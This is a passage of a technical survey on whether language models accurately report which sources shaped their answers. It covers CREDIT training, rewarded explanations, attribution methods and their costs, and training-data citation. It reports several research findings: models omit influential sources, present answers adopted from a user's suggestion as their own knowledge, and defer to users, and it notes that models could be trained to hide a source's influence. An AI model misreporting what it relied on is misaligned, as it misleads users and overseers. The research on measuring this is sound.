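Overall, CREDIT did only about as well as the earlier rule of crediting a suggestion whenever the answer matches it. The table splits the results on the 1,708 questions by whether the suggestion was correct.

| Model | Correct suggestion, CREDIT | Correct suggestion, matching | Wrong suggestion, CREDIT | Wrong suggestion, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
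| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Matching beats CREDIT for all three models when the suggestion is wrong. When the suggestion is correct, matching is close to chance for the Qwen models, which often answer correctly without it. DeepSeek-R1-7B answers fewer questions correctly by itself, so its agreement usually depends on the suggestion. Over all 1,708 questions, matching beats CREDIT for both DeepSeek models, by 0.87 to 0.80 and 0.82 to 0.79.

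A fairer test of what the report adds uses only answers that agree with the suggestion. Matching scores 0.50 on these because it credits every suggestion. CREDIT scored 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, 0.75 for Qwen3-14B and 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1-7B. This improves on what the user can already see, but by much less than the rise from 0.49 to 0.86. When Qwen3-8B agreed with a correct suggestion, its closing line was right in 60% of the influential cases and 82% of the non-influential ones.

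In most of the remaining false attributions, the model credits a source that agrees with its answer but didn't change it. Zhou and colleagues counted 142 false attributions for Qwen3-8B across six kinds of source, and in 139 the answer agreed with the source. Annotators examined 50 of the false attributions and found that in 48 the model would have given the same answer without the source. They also examined 50 omissions, and in 32 the model presented an answer it had adopted from the source as its own knowledge. In one omission, the model accepted a user's suggestion that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas* and reported that it had relied on nothing, although it had answered "Bobby Ewing" in all four reruns without the suggestion.

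The model made errors more often when it was unsure. When its answer agreed with a non-influential source, it credited the source in 40% of cases if three of the four reruns gave the same answer, and in 16% if all four did. Some of these credits may be right about the particular response, because reruns show what a model usually does, and a model that usually knows an answer can still defer to a search result on one occasion.

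### Transfer to other sources

If the model learned to judge dependence in general, it should also report accurately on kinds of source missing from its training. The table shows Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy before training, after training on user suggestions alone, and after full CREDIT training.

| Source | Part of CREDIT training? | Untrained | Suggestions only | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
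| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI system's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Tag in the question's metadata | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User who claims to be an expert | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training only on users' suggestions made the model's reports about tool outputs much worse. The model had learned to credit either the user's suggestion or nothing. On a separate set of questions, it wrote "none" for 63 of the 75 tool outputs that had influenced its answers. Adding retrieved passages to the training helped little. Reports about tool outputs and another AI system's answers improved substantially only once the training included those sources.

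Full training did carry over to metadata tags and claimed expertise, though the table's gains overstate how much. When the sources were worded differently, the gains shrank from 0.24 to 0.04 for metadata and from 0.11 to 0.08 for expertise, partly because the untrained model already did better on the new wording. If copying the metadata tag counts as a credit, the metadata gain on the original wording falls from 0.24 to 0.13.

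FaithEval's misleading science passages are longer and more varied than those used in training. Balanced accuracy on them rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the training run. Most of the gain came from a drop in false attributions, from 65% to between 21% and 38%.

When Zhou and colleagues put a wrong answer in a neutral note in the system prompt, the trained model followed it almost every time and answered only 1% of questions correctly. The model still credited influential notes of this kind in only 2% of cases. The researchers did not test whether including such notes in training would help.

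Training on one source at a time also helped when two sources conflicted, raising balanced accuracy from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79 across three models. However, when the influential source was another AI system's answer, the Qwen models still named it in only 8% to 9% of cases. A rule that credits whichever source's answer matches the model's did at least as well as CREDIT, scoring 0.82 to 0.96, but it performs at chance when comparing only sources that match.

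### Rewarding explanations

Another approach is to reward a model directly for mentioning a factor if, and only if, that factor changed its decision. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) changed the input by inserting either a single word, such as "secretly" in a sentence about someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

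Researchers compared a model's decisions with and without an insertion to see whether the insertion was influential, then had the model explain the decision it made with the insertion. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out a non-influential one, and 0 otherwise. Half the examples had influential insertions, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn only half the possible reward.

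The measure is the correlation between influence and mention, which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports unrelated to influence. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B on inserted words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on hints. If the two error rates were equal, 0.664 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between these answers and the actual influence rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. Yet these models still failed to mention influential insertions in their explanations. As with VFT, a model that can report an influence in one format may not report it in another. For hints, both models' published scores on this test are identical to their scores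 after reinforcement learning, so one pair may be a copying error.

The labels can also become outdated, because the researchers measured influence once, before training, and a model's decisions can change as it learns. Part of the improvement may therefore come from decisions shifting towards the old labels. Zhou and colleagues avoid this in their evaluation by rerunning each trained model.

They also tried reinforcement learning with a similar reward on closing lines, but balanced accuracy reached only 0.51. In their version, about 79% of attempts did not depend on the suggestion, so a model could earn most of the reward by always writing "none". It could also earn the reward by no longer adopting suggestions. They left out several parts of the original method, including the equal split, and drew no conclusion about whether that method works.

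### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the other answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a second language model to judge whether a model's reasoning is faithful. The judge reads the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what that model would have answered without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is correct. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times and, if a version passes, trains on it.

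In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b argued that the act was minor and agreed. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate but still agreed, and it disclosed its deference by writing that it would adjust its response to the user's view.

On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influential cues the judge could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. This is a balanced accuracy above 0.92, higher than CREDIT's, but the judge read reasoning that users often cannot see. The questions were also simpler, with only two possible answers.

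A judge that saw only the answer did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. Hase and Potts also report a larger gain than with VFT, at 27 points compared with 5. They measured both on a scale that combines the two error rates:

score = √[ (1 − omission rate) × (1 − false-attribution rate) ]

Explaining the test to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those trained with CREDIT, helped noticeably without any training, although training did 25 points better than the best prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that a stricter instruction helped small models little, so model size may matter. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because Hase and Potts asked for better reasoning rather than a closing line.

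The training worked poorly for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. It raised the score for these only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. When the two inputs differed in more general ways, for example by asking about the most instead of the least, the judge's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and it did not improve on one general-knowledge benchmark.

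Another method is to ask the model for a confession after it answers. Zhou and colleagues compare CREDIT with 2025 work on this method by Joglekar and colleagues, who, they say, trained the model but didn't measure influence by changing the input or check for false attributions. That work therefore doesn't show whether a confession distinguishes a source that influenced the answer from one that didn't.

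### Introspection or a learned prediction

A trained model could write accurate reports without access to how it produced the answer. It might learn that a credit is usually correct for obscure trivia but not for famous facts. In the bridge example, it could use that pattern alone to credit the passage for the obscure bridge and write "none" for the famous one.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well such a shortcut could work. Using only cases where the model's answer agreed with the suggested one, they trained a separate classifier to predict from the question and the suggestion whether the suggestion had influenced the answer. For a random pair of cases, one influenced and one not, the classifier ranked the influenced case higher 78% of the time. Adding the model's report, given in its closing line, raised this to 87%. Much of the dependence was therefore predictable from the prompt, but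 the report added some information.

That information may come from the model's confidence in the answer. However, CREDIT did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer. For Qwen3-8B on the larger set, CREDIT's balanced accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.63 for asking. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the reports are accurate, not that they are introspective. They say that showing introspection would require cases where nobody could predict the dependence from the supplied information.

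The evidence from transfer is mixed. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama only on inserted words, and it reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints. They take this as a sign that it learned something more general than mentioning the inserted word. Qwen showed no transfer from inserted words to hints, and neither model showed transfer from hints to inserted words. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and more general changes to a question, and leave open whether their method produces introspection.

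A more direct test would train a second model on the first model's removal results. If the second model predicted the first model's dependence on a source just as well from the same prompts and answers, the first model's reports would give no evidence of special access to its own processing. Hase and Potts describe earlier work that made this kind of comparison on a simpler task and found that models predicted their own outputs more accurately than another model could.

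A learned prediction can still be useful on questions and sources like those in the tests. But it can fail without warning elsewhere, as it did for system-prompt notes, and users may take "RELIED ON: none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a developer could use the same removal results to train a model to hide the influence of its sources. For high-stakes answers, they recommend also rerunning the model without each source.

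## What each method costs

Removing a source and recomputing tests whether the answer depends on that source more directly than asking the model does, but it takes far more computation and sometimes needs access that the tester doesn't have. The amount of computation depends on the number of sources and on whether the tester generates new answers or scores the original one.

### Counting the work for one answer

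Suppose a prompt contains 20 passages of 200 tokens each, and the answer is 300 tokens long. The table shows the extra work needed to attribute this answer. The figures are calculated, not measured, and exclude the short question.

| Method | Extra runs | Tokens read | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report written with the answer | 0 | Almost none | Some tens |
| Leave-one-out scoring of the original answer | 21 | 86,300 | 0 |
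| Scoring 32 random ablations that keep half the passages | 32 | 73,600 | 0 |
| Four new answers for each removed passage | 80 | 304,000 | 24,000 |
| The same, with 5,000 reasoning tokens per answer | 80 | 304,000 | 424,000 |
| Scoring every pair as well | 190 more | 741,000 more | 0 |

For leave-one-out scoring, the model reads the full prompt and answer once (4,300 tokens), then 20 versions with one passage missing (4,100 tokens each). A random ablation is 2,300 tokens long, so 32 of them take less reading than 21 leave-one-out passes. The gap widens with longer prompts. With 100 passages, the model would read about 2 million tokens for leave-one-out scoring and about 330,000 for 32 random ablations, though an answer that draws on many passages may need more than 32.

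A model can process all the tokens of a given text at once, but it has to generate new tokens one after another, and commercial services usually charge several times as much for output as for input. Regeneration is especially expensive with models that reason before answering, since reasoning makes up almost all of the 424,000 tokens in the table.

Scoring takes less computation but has a problem with reasoning models. If the tester removes a passage but keeps the model's original reasoning, any fact the model copied from the passage into that reasoning is still available, and the passage's score will be too low.

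A self-report takes little compute to generate, but the instruction to cite can make the answer worse. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, compared answers to questions about long documents with and without that instruction. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own. With the instruction, GPT-4o's average score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 60.2 to 52.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 1.5 points, and Qwen3-8B gained 0.9. The instruction required tags and sentence numbers throughout the answer, so asking for a single line of citations at the end may do less harm.

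### What access each method needs

Regeneration needs only repeated calls with different prompts, which any developer using a commercial model can make. Scoring needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces withhold. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on requests to 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. *LLMbench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini models returned usable log-probabilities, but Anthropic's public interface for Claude returned none.

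Even an interface that returns probabilities may not allow leave-one-out scoring, which requires the probability of the original answer after a source is removed from the prompt. Commercial interfaces typically return only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, according to *Auditing the Judge* (2026). They also return probabilities only along the sequence the model selected, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025). If the model writes a different answer to the shortened prompt, the interface may not return the probability of the original one.

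The tester can work around this if the service lets callers supply the beginning of a reply. They feed in the original answer up to a certain point, request one more token, and look for the original next token among the top 20. Checking all 300 tokens of the answer under 21 prompts would take 6,300 calls, but if only a two-token year matters, 42 calls are enough.

The limit of 20 tokens rarely matters when the answer is a single "yes" or "no". *Auditing the Judge* found almost no difference between results from the full set of probabilities and results from the top 20. Both words were missing from the top 20 in at most 7 of 4,883 cases.

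If the model's probabilities aren't available, a tester can estimate them from repeated answers, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests, but this is less efficient than a single pass. In the example of the half-remembered bridge, the year had a probability of 0.55 without the passage. Estimating that probability to within 0.10 with 95% confidence would take about 95 answers.

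Methods that use gradients or attention need the most access, because the tester has to run the model and record its internal computations. Most commercial models don't allow this.

### Shortcuts for leave-one-out scoring

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores by reusing earlier computation, testing sources in groups and replacing a large model with a smaller one. Liu and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The table shows what each shortcut saves and how well its assumptions held on HotpotQA. The speed-ups come from the paper's formulas, except the one for caching, which was measured.

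| Shortcut | Speed-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse cached computation | 2× in theory, 1.6× measured | Almost unchanged |
| Score paragraphs first, then sentences in the best ones | Up to the number of sentences per paragraph | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| Score with an 8-billion-parameter model | About 9× | Correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores |
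| Score with a 1-billion-parameter model | About 70× | Correlation of 0.88 |
| Shortlist ten sentences with the 8-billion model, then rescore them with the large one | About 6× for 41 sentences | Shortlist includes 85% of the most influential sentences |

Caching works because a token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point. If the tester removes the tenth passage, the model can reuse its computation for the first nine. In the example with 20 passages, caching reduces the number of tokens the model must process for the shortened prompts from 82,000 to 44,000. Liu and colleagues recommend always using caching, since it changes the scores only through tiny rounding errors.

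Grouping sentences narrows the search. With ten paragraphs, the tester might remove each one in turn, select the two with the highest scores, and then test only the sentences in those two. But duplicated facts score low, so the tester may discard them before testing any individual sentences. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend removing duplicates from the prompt first.

A smaller stand-in model computes how likely each token of the large model's answer is with and without a source. This could work even for a commercial model that returns only text, although the scores would then describe the stand-in. When Liu and colleagues replaced the small Llama with a model from another family, the results got somewhat worse.

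A small stand-in model can also misjudge how much the large model's answer depends on a passage, even when the two models' scores correlate highly overall. For example, the large model may be able to give the famous bridge's opening date without the passage, while the small one can't. The passage would then score high on the small model even though the large model's answer didn't depend on it. Rescoring the shortlisted passages with the large model would correct this, but it can't recover an influential passage that the small model left off the list.

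Liu and colleagues made leave-one-out scoring more than 300 times faster by combining the shortcuts. Attributing an answer then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is high when the most important sources rank first. It was 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out scoring when they treated the sentences that human annotators had marked in HotpotQA as the correct sources.

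Those annotations mark the sentences that support an answer, which may differ from the ones the model needed to produce it. Liu and colleagues report that the shortcuts matched the human annotations better than they matched the large model's own leave-one-out scores, so the 10% figure probably understates the loss when the goal is to find the sentences the model needed.

For very long prompts, it may be possible to separate the cost from the number of sources altogether. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing every single token with a number of model evaluations that depends only on the error allowed, ε:

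evaluations needed ∝ √log(1/ε) / ε

The paper also proves that, in its theoretical setting, no method can reduce this number of evaluations by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that the model's response to removals is stable in a certain sense. Experiments showed signs of this stability, but the algorithm itself was tested only on a small retrieval task. For ε = 0.01, the expression is about 215, multiplied by an unknown constant. That could be far fewer than the 4,000 evaluations needed for 4,000 separate tokens, but it would not help with 20 passages, where 21 evaluations give exact scores.

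### Reading gradients and attention

Some methods identify sources from the computation that produced the answer, instead of removing each source in turn. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, MIRAGE, for answers based on retrieved documents. MIRAGE first finds the tokens in the answer that depended on the documents as a whole. For each token, it measures the KL divergence between the model's probabilities with all the documents present and with none. A token counts as sensitive to the documents if its divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

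The second step traces each sensitive token to a document. Let y be the token in the answer and y* the token the model would have preferred without documents. For every token j in the documents, MIRAGE computes

score(j) = size of the gradient of [ p(y) − p(y*) ] with respect to token j

The gradient measures how strongly a tiny change in the numbers representing token j would affect the model's probability of y relative to y*. MIRAGE selects the tokens with the top 5% of these scores and cites the documents that contain them.

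The number of gradient calculations depends on the number of sensitive tokens, not on the number of passages. If 30 of the 300 tokens in the example were sensitive, the method would require 30 gradient calculations, each taking roughly as much computation as reading the prompt. That is no less computation than 21 leave-one-out passes, but with hundreds of passages, leave-one-out would take more.

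Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with self-citation on open-ended questions with five documents each. They had two models write answers with citations, then removed the citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones to the same text. A separate model judged whether the cited documents supported each sentence.

| | Precision, self-citation | Precision, MIRAGE | Recall, self-citation | Recall, MIRAGE | F1, self-citation | F1, MIRAGE |
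|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 41.4 | 44.7 | 24.3 | 46.5 | 30.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9 | 26.2 | 19.8 | 29.1 | 26.0 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE clearly did better for Zephyr, but for Llama 2 it found more of the support while also making more wrong citations. Both models were easy to beat because they left more than half of their sentences without any citation. They also date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how MIRAGE would compare with current models' citations.

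An example from Qi and colleagues shows why it is awkward to judge this kind of method by whether the cited document supports the claim. When asked how a library's security alarm works, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms. According to the third document, entering a code stops the siren after a false alarm. Self-citation credited this document and MIRAGE credited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count in MIRAGE's favour because the document doesn't support the claim. However, the question didn't mention a keypad, so the model may well have taken the idea from that document and garbled it, in which case MIRAGE missed a source that shaped the answer.

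*Reading Citations from Attention* describes a simpler method that uses a single attention head. The researchers choose the head once for each model, using 200 sample documents and questions. While the model writes a clause, a good head gives most of its attention to the document sentence closest in meaning. If nothing in the document matches, the head should not focus on any one sentence.

After that, the model answers once, without an instruction to cite, and the software records where the head's attention goes. For each clause, it adds up the attention on every source sentence and converts the totals into shares that sum to one. It then computes

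confidence = largest share − entropy of the shares / log(number of sentences)

The second term is 0 if all the attention is on one sentence and 1 if it is spread evenly. The method cites a source if the confidence is above −0.7, and also cites any other sentence whose share of the attention is more than half the largest share. With 20 sentences, evenly spread attention gives 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so the clause gets no citation. If one sentence has 60% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the confidence is about −0.02, so the clause gets a citation.

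The table shows citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, the benchmark that Chuang and colleagues used to evaluate SelfCite. The middle column is for a method that adds citations to a finished answer by matching its clauses to source sentences with similar meanings.

| Model | Model writes the citations | Matching by meaning | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 65.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 67.5 | 85.3 |
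| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | Not tested | 86.4 |

The first three models were not specially trained to cite, and the two lowest scores partly reflect trouble with the required format. LongCite-8B's result is more informative because its developers had trained it to cite, and attention still scored 14.4 points higher than the model's own citations. SelfCite reached 79.1 with the same starting model, although the two studies' scores are only roughly comparable.

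These results show that attention is good at locating supporting text. GPT-4o judged only whether the text supported the answer, and the researchers chose the head because it was good at finding sentences with matching meanings. The head might therefore focus on the passage about the famous bridge even if the model could have given the year without it. *Reading Citations from Attention* does not test this by removing the passage. Its limitations section is about merging fine-tuned models, an unrelated topic, and appears to come from another paper.

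Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, for one of their models, average attention poorly predicted the effect of removing a source. Anyone who wants to use a particular attention head to measure dependence should therefore first compare it with removal results on the same model.

### Moving the cost into training

CREDIT runs removal tests during training so that the finished model can report its dependence on sources in a single run. Zhou and colleagues compare this with rerunning the model for every answer. A removal test takes eight extra generations if the prompt has two sources and the model is rerun four times for each.

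All the experiments in the study, including discarded runs, took about 650 GPU-hours, and training one model would take only part of that. Rerunning each of the roughly 7,500 training questions four times would take about 30,000 generations. Testing all 20 passages for 375 answers like the one in the example would take the same number, though the answers would differ in length. A service that attributes thousands of answers a day could quickly save as much computation as the reruns and training used, if it can train its model and accept the remaining errors. The trained Qwen3-8B's reports were wrong in 16% of 2,121 cases across six kinds of source.

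Removal tests can also work with fewer than the usual four reruns. Zhou and colleagues found that a single rerun without a user's suggestion reproduced the labels from four reruns with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. They call this figure optimistic because the single rerun was one of the four. The influence of most of the suggestions was also easy to label. In a harder case, such as the half-remembered bridge, one rerun is little better than chance.

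### Combining the methods

For routine use, a self-report is usually the only affordable option, and it is enough for a reader who just wants to check the cited passage. If it matters whether answers depend on their sources, the operator should ask the model about this explicitly and run removal tests on a sample of answers to measure how often its reports are wrong.

The sample of sources to test has to include some that the model didn't credit. Testing only the credited sources takes less work because there are few of them, and it reveals false attributions, but it can't reveal influential sources that the model left out. For example, testing only the user suggestions that Claude Opus 5.5 credited would have missed about 113 of the 126 that influenced its answers.

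Suppose an operator has 10,000 answers, each with 20 passages, and the model credited two passages per answer. That makes 20,000 credited and 180,000 uncredited passages. The operator tests 200 randomly chosen passages from each group and finds that 100 of the credited ones and 4 of the uncredited ones were influential. These numbers are invented. Scaling up the two results gives an estimate of 10,000 influential passages that the model credited and 3,600 that it left out:

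omission rate = 3,600 / (10,000 + 3,600) = 26%

A 2% rate of influential passages among those left uncredited can thus mean that the model omits a quarter of its influential sources. The estimate is also very uncertain, since finding 4 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 5.0%, or an omission rate from 9% to 48%. If the operator tested 1,000 uncredited passages and found 20 influential ones, the omission rate would be between 18% and 36%. Most of the tests should therefore go to uncredited passages. With four reruns each, 1,200 tests take 4,800 generations, compared with 800,000 for testing every passage in every answer.

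A tester can check a single answer with less computation by removing passages in groups. The tester removes all the credited passages, then puts them back and removes all the uncredited ones.

| Without the credited passages | Without the uncredited passages | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer stays the same | The answer needed the credited passages and no others |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The answer needed something from both groups |
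| Answer stays the same | Answer changes | The answer needed only uncredited passages |
| Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Either group was enough, or the model knew the answer |

Removing all 20 passages distinguishes between the two explanations in the last row. If the answer changes only when all 20 are removed, both groups contain the necessary information. At four reruns each, the three tests take 12 generations instead of 80. Removing many passages at once can change the answer for other reasons, so a surprising result needs checking with a smaller or sham deletion.

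If a mistake would be serious, the tester should then remove passages one at a time, rerunning the model several times for each and removing known copies of a fact together. If the group tests and a quick scoring pass leave five candidate passages, testing each alone takes 20 generations and testing all ten pairs takes another 40. Testing every passage and every pair among all 20 would take 840. A shortlist can miss an influential passage, so the full set of tests may be worth running for a few very important answers.

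The error rates from a sample apply only to the model, instruction and kinds of source in that sample. An operator who changes any of these needs to test a new sample, because the same model can report one kind of source almost perfectly and another no better than chance.

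## When the source is in the training data

An operator can delete a passage from a prompt, but nobody can delete a document from a finished model in the same way. Training adjusts the model's weights a little for every document, and the adjustments run together. To find out exactly what the model would have answered without a document, someone has to train it again with that document left out. This is called leave-one-out retraining. The effect of document d on answer y is

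effect(d) = log P(y; trained on all documents) − log P(y; trained on all documents except d)

If only one local-history page gives the year an obscure bridge opened, leaving that page out of the training data could greatly change the model's answer about the year. Thousands of pages probably give the opening year of a famous bridge, so leaving out any one of them should change almost nothing. Measuring the effect directly requires retraining the model without the page. For a large model, this takes about as much computation as the original training, so in practice people either ask the model for its source or estimate the effect.

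### Invented references

When a model cites a numbered passage in its prompt, it can copy the number. Training documents usually have no such numbers, so a model asked where it learned something has to generate a title and a list of authors from its weights. It can easily produce a convincing reference to a paper that does not exist.

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, had 18 models write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then list references for it. Software looked up each reference in CrossRef, a register of scholarly publications, and accepted it if the register held a title at least 90% similar. The score for each list, CiteVal, combines two shares:

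precision = real references / all references

recall = real references / 5, but at most 1

CiteVal = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 5 is the median number of references per list. A model that gives only two references scores 0.57 even if both are real, so CiteVal is not the share of references that exist.

Average scores ranged from 0.01 for SciTulu-7B to 0.45 for Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web. The best model without search was Llama-3.1-8B at 0.40, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.26. Seven of the models were general models given extra training on scientific papers, and all seven scored lower than the models they came from, so the extra training evidently didn't teach them to name papers correctly.

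An annotator also checked 115 references from two of the models by hand and found that only about 35 existed. That rate isn't typical, because the researchers had picked the topics with the highest and lowest scores. Ten of the real references had nothing to do with the topic. The software agreed with the annotator on 90% of the 115.

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found rates of invented references of 86% and up to 91%. Neither those figures nor the CiteVal scores cover the frontier models of 2026, which may do much better. But even a real reference is weak evidence that the model was trained on the cited paper. Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked for references relevant to the paragraph, and a model can name a relevant paper that it knows only from other papers' bibliographies.

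### Training a model to name its documents

Developers can give every training document an identifier and teach the model to connect it with the document's content. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and its identifier combined the first three letters of their surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

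They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give a document identifier with each answer, and tested it on questions about the other half. The software allowed the model to write only identifiers that existed, so it could cite the wrong document but not invent one.

Whether the method worked depended on where the identifier was placed. When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of each document, the model could rarely name the source of a fact in the test. It had learned to predict the identifier from a whole document, but a question contains only one fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers. When random digits replaced surnames, it still named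 the right document for 39.8%, so it wasn't just guessing from the name in the question.

Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In another version, the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. This version needed the identifier only once per document and reduced the model's prediction ability less. In both versions, the model also had to see each document several times with its sentences in different orders.

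Huang and colleagues extended the idea to real documents, using titles as identifiers. In "passive indexing", they put the title at the end of each stretch of text. In "active indexing", they also had language models write new training text from the documents. Some of it consisted of questions about the contents of a named document, and some consisted of questions that required several documents, with answers that cited them. The new text was about seven times as long as the original documents.

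The table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B and, for comparison, GPT-4.1 with three worked examples. For the first two question sets, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim. For the other two, it had to match the document the question was based on.

| | Wikipedia (ASQA) | Web pages (ELI5) | Scientific papers (SciQAG) | Fictional documents (RepliQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
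| No indexing | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not tested |

Active indexing helped in every case, but at least two thirds of the citations were still wrong. GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly than the trained Qwen models but could not cite web pages or papers. The comparison puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage, because Qwen could choose only from a list of valid titles, while GPT-4.1 had to produce titles without a list. Some web pages also lacked good titles, so a language model generated new ones, which GPT-4.1 could not have learned.

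A model can memorise a document's title more easily than it can cite it as the source of an answer. After active indexing, the model could name 95.2% of the fictional documents when it saw their full text, but only 54.2% when it saw a question and its own answer. Under passive indexing, repeating the documents more often raised the full-text figure from 27.0% to 74.6% but lowered the question-and-answer figure from 7.8% to 6.0%.

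### Whether the named document caused the answer

The scores for Wikipedia show why a correct citation is weak evidence about where an answer came from. Even without indexing, a fifth of the model's citations were correct. Wikipedia titles are mostly the names of people and things, so a model asked when a bridge opened can cite the article with the bridge's name. The article probably gives the year, but the model may have learned it from a travel guide.

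Active indexing doesn't remove this problem, because it trains the model to go from a fact to a document that states it. A model could learn to do this well and still cite a document for a fact it learned elsewhere. This would be post-rationalization with training documents instead of passages.

Fictional documents come closer to a real test. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, the people don't exist and each fact occurs in just one document, so the document that supports an answer is also the only one the model could have learned it from. RepliQA's documents are fictional too, but active indexing adds text that restates their contents, so removing a document but leaving the restatements might not change the answer.

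Neither study retrained a model without the documents it had named, and none of the other work described here used retraining to check a model's account of its training sources. With fictional facts, one retraining run could check many documents, since no two documents share a fact. A researcher could leave out 1,000 of the 100,000 documents together and see which answers the retrained model no longer gives. Real documents overlap, so removing many at once would not separate their effects.

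### Estimating the effect from gradients

Influence functions estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from the finished model. They use gradients, which measure how the loss on a text changes with each weight. The loss is the negative log-probability of the text, so a lower loss means that the text is more likely. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the answer.
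2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the training document.
3. Multiply the document's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian H, a table that records how the gradients of the whole training set change as the weights move.
4. Multiply the result by the answer's gradient, weight by weight, and add up the products.

score(d) = g_answer · H⁻¹ g_d

If training has reached the lowest possible loss, the documents' gradients cancel out. If one document is then removed, the weights move until the remaining gradients cancel out again. They move furthest in directions where H is small, because moving that way raises the loss on the other documents only slightly. With N documents, the weights move by about H⁻¹ g_d / N, and the dot product of this change with the answer's gradient estimates the change in the answer's loss. A positive score means that the answer would be less likely without the document.

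A model with one weight, w, shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose training on ten numbers, one of which is 20, sets w to their average, which is 10. With a loss of ½(w − x)² for each number x, the gradient for 20 is 10 − 20 = −10, and H is 1. The estimated change in w from removing 20 is −10/10 = −1, which gives 9. Retraining without 20 would set w to the average of the other nine numbers, which is about 8.89.

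A model with 8 billion parameters would need a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it. They also shorten each gradient by random projection and store the results in an index that they can search for any later answer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. It compared its estimates with the effect of adjusting the trained model while penalizing large changes from the original, which takes far less work than retraining from scratch.

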